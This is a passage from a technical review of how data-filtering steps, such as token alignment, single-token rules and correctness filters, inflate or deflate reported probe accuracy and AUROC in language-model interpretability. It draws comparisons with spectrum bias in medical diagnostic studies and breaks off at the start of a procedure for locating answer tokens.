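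The surviving Gemma-2-2B pairs also differ grammatically from the original set. Of the 64 original pairs, 32 had a singular noun between the subject and the verb, like "doctor" in the example above, and 32 had a plural one. Eleven of the singular-noun pairs survived, compared with 21 of the plural-noun pairs. Token alignment removed only four pairs, so it cannot account for most of this imbalance. If a study reported only its final sample size, readers might attribute the imbalance to the tokenizer.

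### Longer, rarer and harder

Length, rarity and difficulty are separate properties, so evidence that dropped examples have one of them does not establish that they have the others.

A single-token filter removes answers that a particular tokenizer splits into more than one token, so the removed answers are longer than the kept ones by that tokenizer's count, but not necessarily by another's. A filter on pairs keeps two texts only if they have the same number of tokens. The forms of "esconder" pass because they have three tokens each, while "conoces" has two and is removed along with its partner, which has a different number.

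Multi-token words probably occur less often in the training text on average, but many common names, such as "United States", have several tokens. In PROBCT, the judge removed examples about obscure things before the token filter ran. The filter still removed 30% of the remaining examples for Gemma-3 and 44% for Llama-3, across all five relations combined. Many of the dropped examples must therefore have been about things the judge considered well known. None of the studies in this section compares how often the kept and dropped words occur in training text.

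Filters that require correct answers remove examples that are hard for the language model. A probe may still classify these examples easily, because its task is different. If a filter requires only a certain arrangement of tokens, difficulty has to be measured on the examples it drops.

Zhang and colleagues did this for another filter, on intervention strength. They rescaled each intervention from a constructed code until its overall effect on the model's predictions matched that of the ordinary code. In Gemma-2-9B this succeeded for 478 of 504 cases. Before rescaling, the remaining 26 differed from the ordinary code by an average of 1.98 in their effect on the choice between "is" and "are", compared with 0.75 for the others. After rescaling, the average difference was 0.028 for the matched cases alone and 0.076 when the best attempts at the other 26 were included. The dropped cases were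 harder here, and leaving out these 5% reduced the reported difference by almost two thirds.

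## How dropping examples changes a score, and how to check

A filter's effect on a probe's accuracy depends on the share of examples it removes and how much better or worse the probe does on those examples than on the rest.

### The effect on accuracy

Let r be the retention rate, A_kept the probe's accuracy on the kept examples and A_dropped its accuracy on the dropped ones. The accuracy on all examples is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

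A_all = r·A_kept + (1 − r)·A_dropped

Subtracting this from A_kept gives the inflation, which is the amount by which the filtered score exceeds the score on all examples:

A_kept − A_all = (1 − r)(A_kept − A_dropped)

Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the examples, and the probe is right on 92% of those and 70% of the rest. Its accuracy on all examples is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 83.2%. Reporting 92% would overstate that accuracy by 8.8 points, which is the fraction of examples dropped (0.4) times the difference in accuracy between the two groups (0.22).

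The inflation is small if either factor is small. With the same 22-point gap, a filter that keeps 95% of examples adds 1.1 points, while one that keeps 25%, as a single-token rule would over the 23 languages of X-FACTR, adds 16.5 points. A filter that removes most of the data still adds nothing if the probe does equally well on the removed and kept examples.

If nobody has scored the dropped examples, A_dropped could be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the accuracy on all examples then lies between 0.552 and 0.952. The width of this range is always 1 − r, so readers can work it out for any study that reports its retention rate. If the probe does at least as well as guessing on the dropped examples, the lower limit rises to 0.752. But the probe can do worse than guessing, for instance if most of the dropped examples are positive and it gives nearly all of them low scores.

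Medical researchers have argued over how to treat such cases, because some scans can't be read. Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, compared two ways of scoring CT scans of the heart's arteries in 26 studies with 2,298 patients. Leaving out the unreadable scans gave an AUROC of 0.99 and a sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the test detects, of 98.2%. Counting every unreadable scan as an error lowered these to 0.93 and 92.7%. Schütz considers the lower figures more realistic.

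Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that counting lost results as errors is too pessimistic. They simulated studies of a test that lost 10% of its results at random. Leaving out the lost results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears), while counting them as errors made both about 12% too low. But the simulation assumes that the lost results are no harder to classify than the others, which is the point in dispute for real scans.

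A study can report both figures instead of choosing one. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* does this for ChatGPT's classification of 300 masses as benign or malignant, counting inconclusive answers as errors in the main analysis and excluding them in a second. Probing studies can usually do better, because the researcher can still run the model on the dropped texts and score the probe.

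### The effect on AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of examples, so the AUROC on all examples is not an average of the kept and dropped figures. It also depends on pairs that mix the two groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for such pairs in order to compare groups of people: the chance that a positive example from one group scores above a negative example from the other. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the overall AUROC as a sum of four terms. With kept (K) and dropped (D) examples as the two groups, the sum is:

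AUROC = p_K·n_K·AUROC(K,K) + p_D·n_D·AUROC(D,D) + p_K·n_D·AUROC(K,D) + p_D·n_K·AUROC(D,K)

Here p_K and p_D are the shares of positive examples that the filter keeps and drops, and n_K and n_D are the corresponding shares of negative examples. The positive example's group comes first in the brackets.

In this example, a filter keeps three of five correct replies and three of five wrong ones. The probe gives the kept correct replies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the kept wrong ones 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. It gives the dropped correct replies 0.45 and 0.35, and the dropped wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1.

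| Correct reply | Wrong reply | Pairs | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Kept | Dropped | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Dropped | Kept | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

The probe separates right from wrong perfectly within each group, but its AUROC over all ten replies is 22/25, or 0.88, because it generally scores the dropped replies lower. This could easily happen if the probe reads "The" in those replies and the answer in the others. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the same point about subgroups in general, that good rankings within each one can coexist with a poor ranking overall. A study that reports separate AUROCs for the kept and dropped examples could therefore miss the problem. It also needs a single AUROC calculated over all the scores.

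The range of possible values is also wider for AUROC than for accuracy. If a filter keeps 60% of each class, only 36% of the positive-negative pairs have both examples kept. If the AUROC on those pairs is 0.95 and the dropped examples have no scores, the overall AUROC could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.98.

### When the score rises, falls or stays the same

Filtering doesn't change the expected accuracy if the choice of which examples to drop is unrelated to how well the probe does on them. Ma and colleagues give the example of a urine sample that someone accidentally contaminates. Similarly, a token filter would leave the expected accuracy unchanged if the way a tokenizer splits words were unrelated to anything that affects the probe.

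Dropping examples does not bias sensitivity, specificity or AUROC if, within each class, whether an example is dropped is unrelated to the probe's score. Accuracy can still change if the filter removes more of one class than the other. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of positive and 70% of negative examples correctly, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 80%. If a filter keeps a random 80% of the positives and a random 40% of the negatives, two thirds of the kept examples are positive and accuracy rises to 83.3%, although the kept examples are no easier than the dropped ones of the same class.

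The score rises if the filter removes examples on which the probe does badly, such as rare names whose activations carry little information about the answer, and falls if it removes easy ones. Orgad and colleagues exclude replies without a valid answer, which probably removes easy examples and so lowers the score.

If the rule for dropping examples depends on the label, filtering can add a cue that predicts the label. For example, a researcher might start with 100 correct and 100 wrong replies, half of each beginning with the answer, and mistakenly require the answer at token 1 only in the correct replies. All 50 remaining correct replies would then begin with the answer, compared with half of the 100 wrong ones. The filter alone would raise the AUROC of a probe that detects only whether a reply begins with the answer from 0.5 to 0.75, counting ties as half. Testing the probe on held-out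 replies would not expose the problem if they went through the same filter.

A milder form of this problem can arise even when the same rule applies to both classes. If wrong replies tend to be longer and the filter removes long replies, length will relate to correctness differently in the kept data than in the original data. A probe that relies on length may then score higher or lower, depending on the filter.

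### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades and call it spectrum bias. Developers often evaluate a diagnostic test on people who are clearly ill and people who are clearly healthy, and the test then does worse on the borderline patients doctors also see.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect directly. They applied several antibody tests to 856 blood samples from residents of a German district and compared the results with a laboratory measurement of how well each sample blocked the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate measurements and calculated the tests' performance again. They chose the limits in advance and did the analysis only once, so that they could not search for a striking result. The figures are percentages:

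| Test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline removed | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, borderline removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| In-house test for IgG antibodies | 89.2 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The tests did not change, so the gains come entirely from the choice of samples. The weakest of the four tests gained over 10 points and the strongest about 2, which shrank the spread in sensitivity from 12 points to 4. The Roche nucleoprotein test overtook the spike test, though only by half a point. Filtering probing data could distort a comparison between two probes in the same way, even if both use the same kept examples.

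The same thing happens in machine learning. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The paper classes this as leakage, a term it uses for any mismatch between the test data and the population a claim is about.

Comparisons across many studies give less consistent results. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) analysed 487 studies of medical tests. Accuracy was measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16.

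Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary groups of patients. That difference would raise the 80% test to about 90% on both measures. But only five studies used this design, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The 85 studies that excluded patients with features likely to cause errors showed no inflation on average (a factor of 0.9, interval 0.6 to 1.3).

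Some ways of selecting patients lowered the estimates. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had ratios half as high as studies that chose them by symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that referral may leave out the patients who are easiest to classify, because obvious cases may skip the test and people who are very unlikely to have the disease may never reach it.

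These results show that selecting examples can raise or lower a score, but the sizes of the changes do not carry over to probes. Einhauser and colleagues removed samples that lay close to the boundary between positive and negative. An alignment filter removes texts because of where their tokens fall, which may have much less to do with how hard the texts are to classify.

### Counting and describing the dropped examples

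The simplest check is a table of exclusions by reason and label. Here is an invented one for 1,000 replies and a filter that requires a single-token answer at token 1:

| | Correct replies | Wrong replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| No answer found | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Answer begins after token 1 | 75 | 105 | 180 |
| Answer has several tokens | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Kept | 360 | 240 | 600 |

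The overall retention rate is 60%, but it is 72% for correct replies and 48% for wrong ones. Among the retained replies, a probe that labels every reply correct would be right 60% of the time instead of 50%, so readers need to compare the reported accuracy with the higher baseline. The table also shows that the rule about missing answers is the one most closely related to the label.

Such reporting is often missing, even in a field that has long discussed the problem. Rutjes and colleagues hoped to measure the effect of dropouts and uninterpretable test results, but fewer than half of the 487 studies gave the necessary information.

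The next step is to compare kept and dropped examples on properties that could affect the probe, such as reply length, how often the answer appears in ordinary text, and the language model's own accuracy. A difference matters only if the probe's performance varies with that property, and the kept examples can provide some evidence of whether it does. For example, when rare answers make up a higher share of the dropped examples, the filtered score is probably too high if the probe's accuracy on the kept examples falls steadily as answers become rarer. If the probe does equally well on common and rare answers, the score is unlikely to be inflated much.

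This evidence is only indirect. The direct test is to score the probe on the dropped examples.

### Dropping the same number at random

Filtering changes which examples are in a dataset and also makes it smaller, so a probe may do worse only because it had less training data. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train another probe on a random sample of the unfiltered data that is the same size as the filtered set.

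Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used this control in *Fresh in Memory*. They trained a language model on facts about one set of invented names and then on facts about another, and found that a linear probe could tell from the activations whether a name had appeared early or late in training. The probe might have been picking up only simple properties, such as the size of the activations, so they removed training examples until six such properties had nearly the same joint distribution in both classes.

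They then trained three probes, one on the balanced data, one on an equally large random sample and one on all the data, and compared them on the same held-out test set. At most token positions, the balanced probe did about as well as the random-sample probe. It was noticeably worse at only two of the last ten positions. The researchers needed the random sample to tell how much of any drop in accuracy came from having fewer examples.

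This study didn't use an alignment filter, because every invented name had the same number of tokens and all the test texts already lined up. But the control works equally well for an alignment filter. If a probe trained on the filtered data does worse on unfiltered test data than one trained on a random sample of the same size, the filter has removed something useful for training.

Dropping test examples at random shows how much a score can move by chance. Suppose a probe is right on 832 of 1,000 test examples. About 95% of random samples of 600 would give accuracies between 81.3% and 85.1%. A score of 92% on the 600 examples that pass the filter is far outside that range, so the filter must have selected easier examples. The random samples should contain the same number of positive and negative examples as the filtered set. Otherwise, a change in class balance could be mistaken for a change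 in difficulty.

### Training and testing on both sets

Many studies filter their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the filter affects both. In a two-by-two design, the researcher trains one probe on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then tests each probe on both kinds of data. The researcher should divide the examples before filtering them, so that no test example appears in either training set.

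Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, carried out such an experiment with neural networks that detect severe narrowing of the aortic valve from the heart's electrical signals. Their data covered 258,607 patients. The filtered version left out everyone with mild or moderate narrowing, who made up about 9% of the test patients, and people with certain other valve problems. The AUROCs were:

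| Training data | Tested on filtered patients | Tested on all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered patients | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| All patients | 0.88 | 0.87 |

A study would have reported 0.91 if it had filtered both the training and test sets, and 0.87 if it had filtered neither. The other two cells help explain the difference. For the network trained on all patients, the filtered test set was only slightly easier. The network trained on filtered patients did much better on that set, apparently because it had specialised in distinguishing severe cases from patients without any narrowing. Its advantage disappeared when the test set included intermediate patients.

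Sample size does not explain the difference. Tseng and colleagues also randomly subsampled the full patient group to the size of the filtered one, and the AUROC stayed at 0.87.

The loss in practice was larger than the AUROC suggests. At the decision threshold from the filtered data, the network wrongly flagged 16% of patients without severe narrowing when tested on the filtered data and 27% when tested on all patients. A probe that uses a threshold from filtered data could also raise more false alarms on the full data, so a two-by-two comparison should include accuracy or false-alarm rates at the original threshold.

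The top-right cell is the most relevant to anyone who wants to use a published probe on ordinary text. The cell below it shows how much training on all the data would help.

### Reweighting the kept examples

If filtering leaves some kinds of example underrepresented, the researcher can give the remaining examples of those kinds more weight. In inverse-probability weighting, each kept example counts 1/q times, where q is the chance that the filter keeps an example of that kind.

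Suppose half of 1,000 replies are short and half are long. The filter keeps 90% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, so 450 short and 150 long replies remain. The probe is right on 96% of the kept short replies and 80% of the kept long ones, so its accuracy on all 600 is 92%. Weighting each kept short reply by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each kept long one by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, makes the two kinds count equally, as in the original data. The estimate then falls to 88%.

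The reweighted estimate is correct if the dropped replies of each length are as easy as the kept ones of the same length. If the probe's accuracy on the dropped replies is 70%, as in the first example of this section, the true overall accuracy is 83.2%. Reweighting by length then removes 4 of the 8.8 points of inflation, and the other 4.8 come from differences that length does not capture. The weights also make the estimate less precise. For most purposes, the 600 weighted replies are about as informative as 450 unweighted ones.

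Einhauser and colleagues used the same technique for a different purpose. They examined almost every participant who had tested positive for antibodies but only 426 of the 3,753 who had tested negative everywhere, so each of those 426 had to count as about nine people. The researchers could set the weights with confidence because they had chosen the sampling rates. Someone using an alignment filter usually has to estimate each example's chance of being kept, based on properties such as length, frequency and topic.

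Reweighting fails when the filter removes a whole class of examples. A single-token rule keeps no multi-token answers, so q is zero for them and no weight can make up for the missing examples. Reweighting can still correct for topic or frequency among the single-token answers, but to apply the result to multi-token answers, the researcher would have to assume that the number of tokens makes no further difference, an assumption that can't be tested with the kept data. Otherwise, the researcher has to score the dropped examples or report the range of possible accuracies. A single-token rule keeps 41% of the English facts in X-FACTR, so an accuracy of 92% on the kept facts would be compatible with anything from 38% to 97% on all of them.

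### Reading examples that lack the position

Dropped examples are harder to score if they lack the token position that the probe reads. For example, a three-token reply has no tenth token, and a refusal has no answer token. The researcher then has to choose tokens by a second rule that works for every example, such as reading the last token of the reply or pooling over all tokens. The researcher also has to apply this rule to the kept examples.

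Suppose the 92% on the kept replies comes from a probe that reads the answer at token 1, and the 70% on the dropped replies comes from a probe that reads the last token. If the last-token probe scores 86% on the kept replies, then 6 points of the 22-point difference come from the change of position and 16 from the replies themselves. With a retention rate of 60%, selection then inflates the score by 0.4 × 16, or 6.4 points, instead of the 8.8 points calculated from the full difference.

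The last-token probe needs to be trained on last tokens, because probes often transfer poorly between kinds of token. Its training data should include both kept and dropped replies, or the kept replies will have an advantage unrelated to their difficulty. Even then, the 16 points apply only to the last token. If the dropped replies are longer, their last token may be further from the answer and may have lost more of the information, which would make those replies look harder than they are. Checking whether the gap stays about the same under several token-selection rules that cover every example gives some protection against this.

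## Whether the kept examples are easier to probe

No published study seems to score the same activation probe on both the examples an alignment filter keeps and the examples it drops. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a word's letters in its activations, still lacked this comparison in November 2026. It pools single-token and multi-token words and lists this as a limitation, because the last token of a multi-token word may hold different information.

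None of the closest studies directly tests whether the kept examples are easier to probe. Some score one probe on two groups of examples but split the examples by whether the model answered correctly. Others compare single-token with multi-token words but don't test a probe for a concept. The rest measure something other than probe accuracy.

### Right and wrong paths through a tree

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models small branching trees with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. The models had to write the path on a final line beginning with "PATH". The researchers collected the activations at the node numbers in that line and trained two linear probes on half of the 1,000 puzzles. One probe predicts how many steps apart two nodes are, and the other how far a node is below the top of the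 tree.

On the other half of the puzzles, both probes did better on responses in which the model got the whole path right than on the rest. The gap appeared in all three sizes of reasoning model, and for the distance probe it persisted on trees deeper than those in its training data. The paper plots the gap layer by layer but does not state its size.

This is the right design, but it filters by correctness rather than token count. A model that represents the tree poorly will tend to write a wrong path, and its activations will tend to encode the distances poorly, so a lower score on wrong responses is unsurprising. The number of tokens in a word has no such direct link to what a probe measures. The correct and wrong responses may also come from different puzzles, since paths with an extra stop are longer and probably cause more errors.

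The same study lost responses to alignment. If a response departed from the expected format, the researchers could not match node numbers to tokens and had to discard it. The distance errors below are mean squared errors at the best layer, and the last column counts the correct responses available for a later experiment:

| Model | Whole path right | Activations extracted | Error of distance probe | Correct responses used |
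|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 71.9% | 1.23 | 114 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 88.6% | 0.58 | 353 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 92.4% | 0.40 | Not stated |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 99.1–100% | 1.30 | 13 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 99.1–100% | 1.34 | 36 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 99.1–100% | 1.25 | 90 |

The chat models got most puzzles wrong but lost almost no responses, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the alignment failures. Among the reasoning models, though, the share of usable responses rises with accuracy. These models reason at length before they answer, and the study stopped every response at 2,000 tokens, so some responses may never have reached the line with the path. The paper gives no probe scores for the lost responses.

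The later experiment deleted the directions the probes had found and checked whether the model could still solve the puzzle. Dawes and colleagues ran it only on responses that had been exactly right. This left 13 for the smallest chat model, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by 7.7 points. On mathematical word problems, the reported correlations between predicted and true values (0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the largest reasoning model) also cover only problems the model solved. That model solved 91% of the problems, so the filter dropped few.

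*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares probes with a language model that judges solutions, and excludes solutions that hit the length limit before giving an answer. When the researchers tripled the limit, 37% of the cut-off problems in that run still did not finish. Counting these solutions as wrong would raise the error rate, but according to the paper, the effect on the comparison between probe and judge is unknown.

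### Words of one token and words of several

In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) compared BERT's vectors for words it keeps whole and words it splits, the same division a single-token filter makes. They tested how well the similarity between two vectors matched the similarity in meaning. The match was often worse for split words, but among nouns with several meanings it was better for the split ones.

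The study also found that, among nouns with one meaning, words in pairs that BERT leaves unsplit were typically about 160 times as common as words in pairs where it splits both. To control for this, Garí Soler and colleagues built a smaller dataset of words from a narrow range of frequencies, which cut the ratio to about 4. A researcher would need a control at least this strict to attribute a gap in probe scores to tokenization.

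Another task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They trained on pairs in which BERT keeps the shared word whole, and tested on both whole and split words. A single-token rule would keep 92% of the 6,066 pairs with BERT's tokenizer and 83% with that of XLNet, another language model. It would also change the class balance. Among BERT's test pairs, the meaning is the same in 48% of those with whole words and 74% of those where both forms are split, because split words tend to be rare and rare words tend to have few meanings.

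Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, use a method closer to reading an activation. They took the activation at the last token of a name and trained a single prompt vector that makes the model write out the name from that activation alone. Their best models recovered up to 65% of names exactly. The figure was 9% for random three-token sequences, so the method does not work well on arbitrary text.

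They then divided the names by token count and by how often each occurs in a large training corpus. Success depended mainly on frequency and less on token count, though the two are correlated. The test should exaggerate the difficulty of long names, because the model has to reproduce every token, so the weaker effect of token count is stronger evidence than it may seem. A probe that only has to tell whether a place is in Europe needs much less information from the activation.

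A single-token filter would have removed 87% of these names. The remaining names would probably have been easier, mostly because short names are common. If that holds for probes too, weighting the kept examples by frequency could correct much of the inflation in reported accuracy.

Language models also seem to handle split words in a prompt well. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) tested whether BERT can supply typical properties of nouns. Split nouns were significantly more common among the failures in only 4 of 11 sentence patterns, and the effects were weak. In this test the split word is part of the question, whereas the much larger gaps on multi-token facts concern answers that the model has to produce.

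### What happens at the last token

Even if split words are no harder, their activations may differ in ways that affect a probe. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives the best evidence of this. The researchers trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify, from a single activation, the token at that position, any of the three before it, or the one after it.

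At the last token of a multi-token name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens, including "Star" in "Star Wars", did not show this drop. The researchers think the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name. In a word like "northeastern", which Llama-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", the tokens mean little by themselves, so discarding them would lose little information.

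The researchers tested only the factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. The result from these prompts alone might apply only to names the model knows well. But the researchers found the same pattern in multi-token words from Wikipedia articles (80,606 words for Llama-2-7b), which they did not filter by correctness, so the correctness filter did not create the effect.

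These probes identify tokens rather than concepts, and a model can lose the token "astern" while still representing the meaning of "northeastern". The loss could raise or lower a concept probe's accuracy. A probe that partly memorises words would do better on single-token words, where the word's identity is a strong cue. A probe that detects meaning might do equally well on single-token and multi-token words once the model has combined the tokens into a word.

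The choice of layer matters for the same reason. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how often researchers could recover the whole word from an activation in four models. The rate rose over the first several layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The peak rate varied most between models for misspelled and multi-token words. A gap between kept and dropped examples at one layer of one model may therefore be smaller or larger at other layers or in other models.

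Splitting words into several tokens can also make a held-out test too easy. *Character Information in Language Models* keeps test words out of training but not their tokens, so the last token of a test word may already have appeared at the end of a training word. A probe can then score well by recognising that token. Single-token words do not have this problem, so the dropped multi-token words could look easier to probe than they are.

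### Interventions on inputs the model gets wrong

Studies that intervene on activations report clearer numbers, but these measure how well a hypothesis predicts the model's behaviour rather than how well a probe classifies. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) investigated how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price lies between two limits. They hypothesised that Alpaca checks the price against each limit separately and outputs "yes" if it passes both.

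To test this, they located the part of the activation that should hold the results of the checks and swapped it between two prompts. Intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Swapping randomly chosen parts gives about 0.5. The peak values over all tested layers and positions were:

| Examples | Alpaca's own accuracy | Peak intervention accuracy |
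|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The score is 17 points higher on examples Alpaca answers correctly than on those it gets wrong, but keeping only the correct ones raises the overall score by just 2 points. The formula for inflation gives about the same increase, since Alpaca gets only 15% of the examples wrong. The match is rough because each figure is a separate maximum.

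Some of the 17 points come from the measure itself. The hypothetical procedure always gives the right answer, so any mistake by the model counts as a departure from it, whatever the cause. The score of 0.71 is still well above the baseline, and the pattern over layers and positions correlates at 0.84 with the pattern in the main experiment. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. They had also restricted all the prompts to limits between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made errors outside that range, so even the main experiment leaves out some hard inputs.

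*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. The study replaced the activity of all other components with averages and checked whether the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Since there are only two names, the circuits chose the right one on most of the model's errors.

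The effect of such gaps on an overall score again depends on how common errors are. The second task in the table asks a small model trained on code to predict the next argument name in a function's documentation. The agreement on all prompts follows from the other columns:

| Task and circuit | Prompts the model got wrong | Agreement on correct prompts | Agreement on errors | Agreement on all prompts |
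|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, built by hand | 0.9% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| Documentation, built by hand | 35.4% | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| Documentation, found automatically | 35.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

Dropping the errors would add less than a point to the score in the first row, despite a gap of 84 points. In the second row it would add nearly 15 points, though the gap is half as large. In the third it would lower the score slightly, because that circuit reproduces errors a little better than it reproduces correct answers.

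Part of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors reflects how undecided the model was. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues then selected correct answers on which the model had been as undecided as it was on the errors, and agreement on those was 46.7%. In the indirect-object task, however, the gap remained after such matching. They found components missing from the hand-built circuit for that task, and restoring them raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a new test. A study restricted to correct answers would not have revealed that the circuit was incomplete.

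Both intervention studies compare correct with wrong answers among inputs that are already aligned. Alpaca's prompts follow one template, and the names, places and objects in the indirect-object prompts are all single tokens. The results show what filtering for correctness can hide, which matters because many patching studies filter for both correctness and alignment. However, the two intervention studies provide no estimate for misaligned prompts.

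### A validity filter that raised accuracy by ten points

An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, filtered three benchmarks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Their method finds the step at which a model's reasoning fails. A larger "teacher" model breaks each problem into steps and writes several versions of it, each revealing the solution to one more step than the last. The researchers kept a problem only if the teacher solved every version, since a failure might mean that one of the given steps was wrong.

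They checked the filter by testing Granite 3.3 8B, a smaller model, on the original problems before and after filtering. Subtracting the published counts gives its accuracy on the dropped problems:

| Benchmark | Problems kept | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on kept | Accuracy on dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with dates and times | 1,448 of 1,850 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,176 of 1,319 | 88.9% | 91.2% | 69.2% |
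| Competition mathematics (Math-Hard) | 773 of 1,324 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 22.9% |

An and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to ambiguous or noisy problems and deny that the dropped ones were systematically harder. They point out that the rise on GSM8K was only 2.4 points, but it was small because the filter removed only 11% of the benchmark. Granite scored 22 points lower on the dropped GSM8K problems than on the kept ones, nearly the same gap as on Math-Hard.

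A rough test of the noise explanation is to assume that some dropped problems are faulty and Granite always gets those wrong, while the others are exactly as easy as the kept ones. About 35 faulty problems (2.6% of the benchmark) would then explain the gap on GSM8K, which is plausible. Math-Hard would need about 280 (21%). More would be needed if Granite sometimes answers faulty problems correctly.

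The filter's design suggests a simpler explanation, which is that problems with more steps have more chances to be dropped. The teacher has to solve one version of a two-step problem but five versions of a six-step problem. If it solved each version 95% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would keep 95% of the two-step problems but only 77% of the six-step ones, even if every problem were sound. Math-Hard has the most steps per problem and lost the largest share of its problems. The paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that the kept Math-Hard problems "may skew easier". Some of the dropped problems may well be faulty, but someone would have to read a sample of them to find out how many.

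STaD filters examples by whether another model succeeds, so it selects on difficulty far more directly than a token rule does. But both kinds of filter are more likely to drop an example when more of its parts have to pass.

A much smaller effect appears in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which asks a language model questions about a coding agent's work and calls them "probes", though they involve no activations. The researchers dropped questions that the model could never answer even with the full record, along with two others, and kept 4,799 of 4,855. This raised accuracy with the full record by 0.85 points.

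### Keeping only what the model knows

Some researchers select for correct answers on purpose. Tyagi and Heimersheim argue that a probe should detect a property of the model, such as dishonesty, and not whether the model has its facts right. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1905 and says so, its statement is false but honest. If the dataset labels that statement dishonest, a probe that correctly recognises it as honest is marked wrong.

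Their honesty data come from MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They trained probes on the final, dishonest responses, but only for questions the model had answered correctly under neutral conditions. This filter makes it more likely that the model knew the truth when it said something false. The defence is strong here because a low score on the dropped examples might reflect bad labels.

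The argument is weaker for their spam task, where they kept only emails that the model classified correctly. Whether an email is spam does not depend on the model, so this filter corrects no labels. A probe's score on the kept emails measures how well the probe recovers a classification that the model could already make.

They call their threshold permissive because an email passes even if the model barely prefers the right answer, and they propose requiring a minimum margin. This would give cleaner examples of what the model believes, but they would probably also be easier to probe. *Future Lens* (2023) reports that methods for reading upcoming tokens from a single activation were more accurate when the model was more confident in its next prediction.

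A token rule can't be defended in the same way. Removing a false statement that the model believes can correct a label. But the label of a French sentence about Hamburg is just as accurate as the label of an English one, so there is no error to correct when the rule removes "Hambourg" for taking two tokens.

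## Finding the answer token in free-form responses

Researchers have to locate the answer in a free-form reply before they can probe it. Orgad and colleagues developed a procedure for this that has influenced much of the later work on detecting errors with probes. They read the activation at an exact answer token, which is a token in the part of the reply that states the answer. They define these tokens as the ones that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct, whatever text follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" meets this definition.

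### From reply to probe

For open-ended factual questions, the procedure has six steps:

1. The language model answers each question freely, with no limit on the form of the reply.
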